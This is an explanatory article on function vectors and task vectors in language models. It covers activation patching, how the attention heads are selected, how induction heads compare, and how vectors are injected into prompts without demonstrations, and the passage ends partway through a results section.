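# Function vectors and task vectors as substitutes for in-context demonstrations

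## In-context learning, attention heads and activation patching

Function vectors and task vectors are lists of numbers that researchers extract from a language model while it works from examples in its prompt. Inserting one into the model's computation on a new prompt without examples can make the model carry out the same task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues) and *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson) independently reported this effect in October 2023. The effect helps explain how models pick up a task from a prompt. It might also let people leave out the examples and keep their benefit, but that is harder to establish.

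### Learning a task from the prompt

Take a prompt with three worked examples and an unfinished fourth:

> France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima, Kenya →

A capable language model continues the prompt with "Nairobi", even though the prompt includes no instruction to name capitals and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. Each worked pair is a demonstration, the unfinished item is the query, and together they form a few-shot prompt. A prompt with no demonstrations, such as "Kenya →", is a zero-shot prompt.

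The vocabulary comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They typically gave it 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, each a word or part of a word. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

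Their zero-shot prompts contained a written instruction, but work on function vectors mostly uses the bare query. This is a much harder test because the correct answer to "Kenya →" could be a language, a currency or a continent.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognizes one from its training. The question matters for what a vector could do, because a few thousand numbers might plausibly select a skill the model already has, but less plausibly supply one it lacks. Todd and colleagues describe their vectors as selecting a skill, in that the vector triggers a procedure that the rest of the model performs.

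### The transformer at the last token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. To predict the next token, the model converts the last token's final hidden state into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. In the example, the last token is the arrow after "Kenya", so the model must predict "Nairobi" from the arrow's final hidden state.

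Two kinds of component do the revising. An attention head moves information between tokens. At the arrow, it assigns a weight to every token up to that point, extracts a small vector from each, forms the weighted sum and adds the result to the arrow's hidden state. A feed-forward block works on one token at a time, with no access to the others, and adds its result too. Todd and colleagues write the update at the last token as

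$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its attention head $j$. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights used in much of the early work, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so 448 head outputs go into the arrow's final hidden state.

Applying the equation at every layer gives the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the heads and feed-forward blocks have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They stress that the heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs independently, so a researcher can take one head's output out of the sum and study it alone. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless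 a later layer cancels it.

Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, so only attention heads can move information from the demonstrations to the arrow. If the arrow's hidden state comes to represent "name the capital", it must depend on information moved by the heads, which is why Todd and colleagues searched among them.

Each term in the sum depends nonlinearly on the total of the terms before it, so a vector added at layer 9 changes what all the later heads and blocks compute. A single addition can therefore set off a whole procedure, and its effect is hard to predict from the vector alone.

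### Activation patching

Activations are the values a model computes while producing an output, as opposed to its fixed weights. Activation patching means changing some of these values during a run and observing how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs, which for the capitals task would go as follows.

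1. Clean run: give the model the correct demonstrations and store the output of every attention head.
2. Corrupted run: give it the same demonstrations with the capitals in the wrong places (France → Tokyo, Japan → Lima, Peru → Paris, Kenya →) and record the probability of "Nairobi".
3. Patched run: repeat the corrupted prompt, but overwrite the output of one head with the value stored in the clean run.

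The patching effect is the probability of the right answer in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If "Nairobi" had a probability of 0.10 with the scrambled capitals and 0.25 after the patch, that head's effect would be 0.15. Repeating the patched run for each head lets us rank the heads by their effects. The score used to choose heads for function vectors, the average indirect effect, averages these differences over many prompts and tasks.

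In probing, an older approach, the researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property from a model's hidden states. Good accuracy shows that the property can be read from those states. But as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, the classifier is trained separately from the model, so its success does not show whether the model uses the information. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

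Researchers can test what a location inside a network represents with an intervention related to patching. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that one location inside it holds the sum of the first two. The researcher feeds it 1, 2 and 3, but overwrites that location with the value it took for 4, 5 and 6. If the suspicion is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Probing offers no comparable way to show that the suspicion is wrong. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. The risk is obvious with in-context learning, since a classifier could tell a prompt about capitals from a prompt about antonyms just by the words in it.

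*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original activations were necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, if two heads carry the same information, restoring either one helps, but corrupting only one has no effect. Making a model name capitals by adding a vector to "Kenya →" tests sufficiency, so it does not establish that the model depends on that vector when it has real demonstrations.

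Patching also measures only the effect of differences between the two prompts. The clean and scrambled prompts both list countries on the left and capitals on the right. A head that encodes only that the answer is a capital city would therefore behave similarly in both, and patching would miss it. The bare query "Kenya →" has no demonstrations to provide this information, so a vector built from the top-ranking heads could leave out something the zero-shot prompt needs. The measured effect also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda found that, in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the key words produced peak effects two to five times as high as swapping in similar words.

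### Why anyone would replace demonstrations

Demonstrations work, but they lengthen the prompt, which is the most obvious reason to replace them. The model has to process the demonstrations for France, Japan and Peru again each time a user asks about another country. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, report that in models that also accept images, each demonstration picture can add up to hundreds of tokens to every query. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) estimates that when the prompt changes with every query, computation grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. Storing the computation for a fixed block of demonstrations, known as prefix caching, makes that growth linear, which considerably weakens the case for vectors.

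Demonstrations also take up context space. In models with 2,048-token windows, this put a hard limit on how many would fit. Newer models have far larger windows, so the problem now matters mainly when demonstrations are long or must share the window with a document.

In-context accuracy also varies with the choice and order of demonstrations. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew ten sets of demonstrations for each dataset, put each set into ten different orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions with 15 models. Reordering the same demonstrations gave an average standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points, and swapping in different demonstrations gave about 2.3. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano was similar, at 2.3 points for order and 2.0 for selection. Choosing among many orders by their accuracy on labelled development questions recovered nearly all of the best order's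 accuracy, but an order that worked well on one mathematics dataset did about as well as a random order on another.

The position of demonstrations in the prompt also affects predictions. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved an unchanged block of five demonstrations to different places in the prompt. This changed up to 45.5% of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's predictions when it sorted news stories by topic. On the MMLU benchmark's exam questions, the effect was smaller in larger models.

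These effects are real, but a spread of two points is small. They still partly affect vectors, because someone has to choose the demonstrations used to compute them. But that choice happens only once, and averaging over many prompts can reduce the effect of an unusually good or bad one.

### The two findings of October 2023

Todd and colleagues at Northeastern University used patching to find a small set of heads, ten in GPT-J, that do the most to restore the right answer across many tasks. For each task, they averaged each head's output over many few-shot prompts and summed the averages to get the function vector. Adding the country-capital vector to the hidden state at the arrow in "Kenya →", at an early-middle layer, pushes the model towards naming the capital.

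Hendel and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University and Google, copied an entire hidden state instead of selecting individual attention heads. They ran the model on demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Chile →", and took the arrow's hidden state at an intermediate layer as the task vector. Using a dummy query keeps information about the real query out of the vector. They then ran "Kenya →" without demonstrations and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. This procedure kept around 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy on 18 simple tasks.

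Adding a vector and substituting one both count as injection. The two preprints appeared on the same day, according to Todd and colleagues' (2024) project page.

"Task vector" already had another meaning. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used it for a difference between two sets of weights:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the weights of a pre-trained model and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for its weights after fine-tuning (further training) on a task. Adding a multiple of $\tau$ to the weights strengthens the skill, and subtracting it weakens the skill. When Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a vector for toxic text from GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Such a vector has one entry for every weight in the model, requires fine-tuning to produce, and alters the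 model on every prompt. Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the name for something far smaller, a single hidden state that acts on a single run.

### Two questions and five yardsticks

Experiments on toy tasks can show that a vector causes a model to perform a task, even if accuracy is modest, provided the vector lifts the model well above its unaided performance and an irrelevant vector does not. This causal evidence alone can't show whether using the vector is better than prompting, which requires comparing it with the alternatives. Nearly two years after the original findings, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* that existing vector methods had shown no clear advantage over demonstrations or light fine-tuning, in performance or in efficiency. They were proposing a method meant to improve on the older ones, so they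 had a motive to find those methods lacking.

A convenient measure of how well a vector replaces demonstrations is recovery, the accuracy with the vector divided by the same model's few-shot accuracy. A vector that reaches 60% where demonstrations reach 80% has a recovery of 75%. Gains over the bare query overstate a vector's practical value, because a short instruction such as "Name the capital of Kenya" also needs no demonstrations.

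Using a vector requires computation for each query and one-off work to build the vector, and the balance between the two depends on how many queries follow. Methods also differ in how much labelled data they need. The capitals prompt needs three correct answers, whereas a method that searches for the best layer, or fits the vector by gradient descent, may need hundreds. With that many labels, fine-tuning becomes a serious alternative, including light forms such as LoRA, which trains small added weight matrices.

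Many users can't use vectors, because injecting one requires reading and changing hidden states while the model runs. Anyone with the weights can do this, but a customer who can only send text to a company's server usually cannot. Vectors also allow kinds of control that are awkward to get with a prompt, such as turning a task's influence up or down, combining two tasks, or applying a task at a chosen point in the text. That control might make a vector worth using even when it is less accurate than demonstrations.

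## Finding the attention heads and building the function vector

A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs, so building one requires choosing which heads to include. Todd and colleagues first avoided this choice by averaging GPT-J's whole hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts. They then added the average to the hidden state on prompts without demonstrations. At layer 12, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The hidden state evidently contained some information about the task, but summing the outputs of a few well-chosen heads worked considerably better.

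### The search, step by step

For each task $t$, such as naming capitals, they collected 100 prompts with ten demonstrations and a query. They kept only prompts for which the model ranked the right answer first, because they wanted to study in-context learning that had worked. They then averaged each head's output at the last token:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

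Here $P_t$ is the set of prompts and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$. The queries differ from prompt to prompt, so the average can't single out "Nairobi". It mostly preserves what the prompts have in common, including the task.

Next they made 25 uninformative prompts per task by shuffling the demonstrations' outputs, so that France might go with Lima. They ran the model on each shuffled prompt while overwriting one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The resulting rise in the right answer's probability is that head's causal indirect effect:

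$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is a shuffled prompt, $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer $y$, and $:=$ marks the overwritten value. In the basic form of patching, the new value comes from the same prompt with its labels in the right places. Here it is an average over other prompts, so a high score means that the head's typical output for the task is helpful in general.

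Averaging over the shuffled prompts $\tilde{P}_t$ for each task, and then over the set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, gives the average indirect effect:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \; \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})$$

For GPT-J, $\mathcal{T}$ contained 18 tasks. On each of them, the model did better with ten demonstrations than it would have done by always giving the most common answer. The heads with the highest average indirect effect form the set $\mathcal{A}$, and the function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

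$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

The set of heads $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, and only their average outputs change. Patching every head to find $\mathcal{A}$ is slow, but it has to be done just once per model. A new task then requires running some few-shot prompts and averaging the output of each head in $\mathcal{A}$ over them.

This shortcut depends on the same heads being useful for many tasks. GPT-J provides decent evidence for this, since the heads with large effects were fairly consistent across the 18 tasks. None of these tasks has its answer in the prompt. Todd and colleagues also built vectors for tasks whose answer is in the prompt, such as picking the animal out of a list of objects. These vectors worked too, although they had used no such task to choose the heads.

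### An invented example

Suppose a model has only three heads, A, B and C, and we want function vectors for capitals and antonyms. The numbers here are invented. We make two shuffled prompts per task and record the probability of the right answer, first without a patch and then with each head patched in turn.

| Shuffled prompt | No patch | A patched | B patched | C patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
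| Capitals 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Capitals 2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Antonyms 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Antonyms 2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Subtracting the "no patch" column gives the causal indirect effects. For head A, these are 0.20 and 0.16 on capitals (average 0.18) and 0.12 and 0.16 on antonyms (average 0.14), so its average indirect effect is 0.16. The averages for B and C, calculated the same way, are 0.01 and 0.085. If we keep the two heads with the highest averages, we keep A and C.

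Now we need each head's average output on correctly labelled prompts. Real outputs have thousands of entries (4,096 in GPT-J), but we use two here.

| Task | A | B | C | Function vector (A + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | (2.0, 0.5) | (5.0, −4.0) | (1.0, 1.5) | (3.0, 2.0) |
| Antonyms | (−1.0, 1.0) | (5.0, −4.0) | (0.5, 2.0) | (−0.5, 3.0) |

Head B has the largest output, but the output is the same for both tasks and patching it hardly changes the answer. Summing the outputs of all three heads would have added B's output to both tasks' vectors and made them much more similar. This is one reason why averaging a whole hidden state works less well than choosing heads.

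### How many heads, and where they are

Todd and colleagues tried different numbers of attention heads for GPT-J and chose ten. Accuracy on most of the 18 tasks began to level off around ten heads, though some kept improving with more. For larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to the model's total number of heads.

| Model | Attention heads | Heads in the function vector | Share |
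|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

The figures for the larger models are thus a rule of thumb, and some later models need hundreds of heads.

Even the best heads have small effects individually. The highest average indirect effect was about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. The GPT-J figure means that patching its most influential head raised the right answer's probability by about five percentage points on average. The task information seems to be spread over several heads, which is why the method adds their outputs together.

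In GPT-J, most of the chosen heads are in the early-middle layers, although one is in layer 24 of 28. In GPT-NeoX they are mainly in layers 10 to 20 of 44, and in the Llama 2 models they are closer to the middle. Adding up outputs from different layers makes sense only if those layers represent information in roughly compatible ways. Todd and colleagues point out that every head adds its output to the same running total, and that earlier work had swapped neighboring layers of a transformer with little effect. This supports combining heads a few layers apart more than it supports including the head in layer 24, whose output becomes part of a vector that they usually add at layer 9.

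At the last token, these heads put most of their attention on the demonstrations' outputs. In the capitals prompt, they would attend mostly to "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Lima", and much less to "France", "Japan" and "Peru".

### Induction heads

One would also expect induction heads, the best-known explanation of in-context learning before function vectors, to attend to earlier answers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it, which makes the model more likely to repeat the sequence. If "Ulaanbaatar" has already appeared in a text and the model has just produced "Ulaan", an induction head promotes "baatar".

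*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads were the main source of in-context learning. They appeared during training at about the time small models became better at using context, and removing them made the models worse at it. But copying alone can't complete "Kenya →", because "Nairobi" is nowhere in the prompt, so the model must also represent the relation between countries and capitals.

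Todd and colleagues checked whether their ten GPT-J heads were induction heads. They gave the model random tokens containing a repeated sequence and measured how much attention each head put on the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Three of the ten put 31%, 49% and 56% of their attention there. Several of the others attended to the answers in few-shot prompts but didn't show this pattern on random tokens.

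In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ranked every head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, by its average indirect effect and separately by its induction behavior on repeated random tokens. The top 2% of each list shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The two scores were still related, since in most models the top heads on one list were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

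To find out whether the models depend more on function-vector heads or induction heads, the researchers used ablation, which means disabling heads and measuring the effect. They replaced the output of between 1% and 20% of the heads with its average over the task data, so that it no longer varied with the prompt. They then measured ten-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models.

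Disabling induction heads also did some damage, but this was hard to interpret because the induction and function-vector scores were correlated. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then did about as little damage as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in performance. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

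Unlike injection, ablation tests whether the model depends on the heads when it has real demonstrations. The comparison with induction heads somewhat favors function-vector heads, because their score already measures an effect on answers to few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing doesn't remove this advantage, but the advantage can't explain why disabling induction heads did no more harm than disabling random heads.

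Part of the disagreement with the 2022 work comes from its definition of in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure on models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Copying names and phrases helps a model predict later tokens in a long text, but it has little to do with working out a task from ten example pairs.

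Crosbie and Shutova reached a different conclusion using few-shot tasks in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. When they disabled a few induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to nearly random, and the models lost most of the benefit of demonstrations on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that score highly as both induction heads and function vector heads. This explanation is plausible for language tasks, where they showed this overlap affecting results in their own models, but less certain for abstract patterns, which may depend on matching and copying.

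The two kinds of head also seem to be connected during training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that made the opposite change. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models develop function-vector heads, but they haven't tested this by suppressing induction heads during training. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so induction may well contribute more to few-shot accuracy in a partly trained model than in a fully trained one.

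### Is patching the best way to choose heads?

The average indirect effect is expensive to compute because it requires a separate run for every head and every shuffled prompt. For GPT-J that comes to about 200,000 runs. A common shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect of changing a head's output from the gradient, which measures how the answer's probability responds to tiny changes:

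$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \approx \nabla_{a_{\ell j}} f(\tilde{p})[y] \cdot \left(\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde{p})\right)$$

A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every head. The estimate would be exact if the probability changed linearly between the old output and the new one.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared the shortcut with full patching on Llama-3.1-70B. The estimated and measured effects correlated at 0.983, and the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads and 91% of the top 150. The full rankings correlated at only 0.60, but this probably matters little, since most heads have effects close to zero and their order is largely noise. The shortcut looks reliable for choosing heads, at least in that model.

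Both methods still score heads one at a time, so the scores can be misleading for heads that duplicate each other's information. Heads can also work against each other. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters and divided the task-sensitive heads into "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Keeping the highest-scoring heads tends to select those that help on their own, but it doesn't show whether the model's normal performance depends on a balance between writers and cancellers.

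A head can also strongly affect the answer without representing the task in a general way. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) looked for heads whose outputs represent a concept similarly in different prompt formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Those heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the top 20 of each kind had almost no heads in common. Patching across formats still identified the original function-vector heads, so these seem to be the heads that drive the answer.

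The most direct challenge to patching comes from Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. Their method needs no shuffled prompts. It first estimates what each head normally outputs at a given token, here the colon before an answer, from its average attention over a large body of web text. It then subtracts this expected output $\hat{a}_{\ell j}$ from the head's average on the task prompts:

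$$r_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} - \hat{a}_{\ell j}$$

The method selects the heads with the longest deviation vectors $r$, because their outputs on the task differ most from their outputs in ordinary text. Head B in the invented example has a large output, but it would score near zero if it also produced (5.0, −4.0) in ordinary text.

Choosing which heads to use is a separate decision from choosing whether to add up their raw averages or their deviations. Adler and colleagues tried all four combinations on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 208 heads. They chose ten heads per task and built each vector from 20 question-answer pairs, which is much less labelled data than in the original setting. They tested the vectors on 40 other pairs without demonstrations and repeated the whole procedure with three different splits of the data. The table gives the share of correct answers, with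 the standard method in the first results column.

| Task | Patching heads, raw averages | Patching heads, deviations | Deviation heads, raw averages | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
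| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The two head-selection methods had only two or three heads out of ten in common. Patching mostly selected heads in layers 12 to 15, and the deviation method selected heads in layers 6 to 9. Neither method was reliably better. The deviation method failed completely on capitals and currencies, while patching did badly on translation. On every task, a mixture of the two methods gave the best result or tied for it.

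Picking the best of four results after the test overstates how well mixing would work in practice, because nobody knows in advance which mixture will do best. Using deviations instead of raw averages is a more dependable change. With the heads chosen by patching, it matched or improved the result on all six tasks, with an average gain of 0.20. The heads' ordinary output at a colon seems to interfere when the vector includes it.

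Another reason the standard method scores low is how the vector is added to the model. Adler and colleagues tried adding each head's contribution at its own layer instead of adding the sum at one layer. This raised the standard antonym vector's accuracy from 0.57 to 0.79 and the accuracy of the version with deviations from 0.82 to 0.86, narrowing the gap from 25 points to 7. Averaged over all tasks and methods, accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.57.

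Adler and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why patching sometimes selects poor heads. Patching can measure an improvement only if the shuffled prompt leaves room for one, and some answers are easy to guess from the query. With shuffled labels, Gemma-2-2B still gave the right antonym a probability of 0.35 on average, against 0.04 for the right French word. The patching scores should therefore be noisier for antonyms. But translation had the most room for improvement, and patching did worst there, so guessable answers can't fully explain the poor selections.

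On GPT-J, both selections gave about the same accuracy on the three tasks tested, even though the deviation method found between four and seven of the ten original heads, depending on the task. Vectors built from ten random heads scored between 0.00 and 0.01. So the heads do need to be chosen carefully, but patching is only one adequate way to choose them, and its success on GPT-J didn't fully carry over to a newer model.

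### What each demonstration contributes

Todd and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts, which doesn't show how any one prompt produces its vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied single prompts in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. They summed the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last token of one prompt. They used 20 to 70 heads, with 20 for Gemma-2-2B, twice as many as in the mean-field study.

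To isolate one demonstration's contribution, they blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to that demonstration and the query. This gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration $i$. They then tried to reconstruct the vector of the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each weight $w_i$ depended on the demonstration's position and was the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2-2B, with three, five or ten demonstrations, the reconstructed and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Inserting the reconstructed vector into a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the accuracy obtained by inserting the actual vector.

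Although an attention head outputs a weighted sum, this result was not guaranteed. The weights normally depend on the whole prompt, so removing the other demonstrations could have changed the head's output substantially. The similarity was often 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.925, when Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct a prompt's vector from the demonstrations of other prompts for the same task. Most of what a demonstration contributes is therefore common to the task, and a smaller part is specific to its input-output pair.

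A demonstration's position affects its weight. When Gemma-2-2B processed five demonstrations of the capitals task without letting them influence one another, the weights rose steadily from 0.16 for the first to 0.31 for the last. In the intact model, where later demonstrations can draw on earlier ones, the second had the largest weight, 0.36, and the last had 0.18. On ordinary tasks with ten demonstrations, letting them interact consistently shifted attention towards the earlier ones.

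Content matters more when some demonstrations are ambiguous. In a past-tense task, "let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", while "make → made" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one. With ten demonstrations of this task, the three clear ones received 32% of the heads' attention when the demonstrations couldn't interact and 61% when they could. In a capitalization task with five demonstrations, the two clear ones had weights of 0.51 and 0.48 in the intact model, and the other three had weights of 0.18, 0.00 and −0.09.

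That shift in attention improves the vector. Wang and colleagues separately measured the effects of changes in where the heads attend and changes in what they copy. On ambiguous tasks, the change in attention added at least five percentage points of accuracy in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt layout, while changes in the copied content did so in 56. On ordinary tasks, neither change added as much as five points in 48 of 90 combinations. When all the demonstrations are clear, the model can often build a good vector without relating them to one another.

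More demonstrations should improve the vector, but each added one should help less. Suppose that each demonstration contributes the same task vector plus some independent noise, and that all have equal weight. The noise then shrinks with the square root of their number, so using five demonstrations instead of one removes 55% of the noise, and adding another five removes only a further 13% of the original amount. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why few-shot accuracy levels off. Their interpretation, which they did not measure directly, is that later demonstrations largely repeat what earlier ones contributed.

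The weighted sum still worked fairly well for prompts with 20 demonstrations, tested on two tasks and two Gemma models. Similarities were 0.85 to 0.97, and the reconstructed vectors reached 82% to 112% of the actual vectors' accuracy. The results on ambiguous prompts suggest that for someone with only a few labelled pairs, it is worth choosing pairs that fit only one task.

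## Injecting the vector into a prompt without demonstrations

Todd and colleagues add a function vector to the last token's hidden state, while Hendel and colleagues replace that hidden state with a task vector. The choice matters because a whole hidden state works well as a replacement but poorly as an addition.

### The two recipes

Once the function vector for capitals exists, injecting it takes three steps.

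1. Run the model on "Kenya →" alone, up to a layer about one third of the way through.
2. Add the vector to the arrow's hidden state after that layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally and take the most probable next token as the answer.

With a task vector, the second step instead overwrites the arrow's hidden state in the Kenya prompt with the one from the few-shot prompt ending in "Chile →", at the same layer. The later layers then have to get the country from the "Kenya" token, whose hidden states are unchanged. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but this performed poorly.

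Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write both recipes as one update:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

Here $v$ is the vector, $\alpha$ is the share of the original hidden state that stays, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the injection.

| Setting | Function vector | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| What $v$ is | Sum of selected heads' average outputs | Whole hidden state from a few-shot prompt |
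| $\alpha$ | 1 (add) | 0 (replace) |
| $\lambda$ in the 2023 work | 1 | 1 |
| Layer | Fixed at about one third of the depth | Best layer on a development set |
| Token | Last token of the prompt | Last token of the prompt |

### Choosing the settings

Todd and colleagues injected the vector about a third of the way through each model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX, and 11 of 32, 14 of 40 and 26 of 80 in the three Llama 2 models. A fixed rule like this needs no extra labelled data. Hendel and colleagues instead tried different layers on development questions and kept the best one. Their models all did best at a similar intermediate layer, despite differing in depth.

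The best layer also depends on the task. In a base Llama model, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that function vectors worked best at layer 11 on average for antonyms and between layers 6 and 7 for capitals. In a model that also accepts images, *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) found a peak around layer 19, with weaker results at earlier and later layers. One third of the depth is a reasonable first guess, but someone who wants the best accuracy will probably have to search across layers.

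**Strength.** Da Silva and colleagues point out that a function vector can be short compared with the hidden state it is added to, because it contains the output of only a few heads. The 2023 experiments used a strength $\lambda$ of 1, but later ones often used much higher values. Wang and colleagues tried strengths up to 25 or 30 in Gemma 2 models and up to 4 in two small Llama 3.2 models. They scored each vector by its best accuracy over all combinations of layer and strength. This is a fair way to compare vectors with one another, but it overstates how well they can replace demonstrations, because a user has to choose the settings before seeing the test answers.

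The last token is the natural place to inject the vector, because the model predicts the answer from that token's hidden state. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared positions in Llama-3.1-8B, injecting at the middle layer and averaging accuracy over seven datasets. Function vectors and task vectors both reached about 37 to 38% at the last token, but only 2 to 3% at the prompt's fourth token. Injecting at each of the last five tokens gave 32% for function vectors and 18% for task vectors. Repeating the injection at every fourth layer reduced accuracy with function vectors to 6%.

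*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) similarly found that both kinds of vector tended to work only at the colon just before the answer. Researchers usually extract the vectors from that same kind of token.

A one-token answer needs only one injection. For longer outputs, Todd and colleagues added the vector at the last token of the prompt and again at every token the model generated. They used this version to test function vectors in ordinary sentences.

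### Function vectors on bare queries and shuffled prompts

The main tests covered six tasks: antonyms, capital cities, capitalizing a word, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues also tried 34 more tasks on two of the models. They tested each vector on queries without demonstrations and on prompts with ten demonstrations with shuffled outputs.

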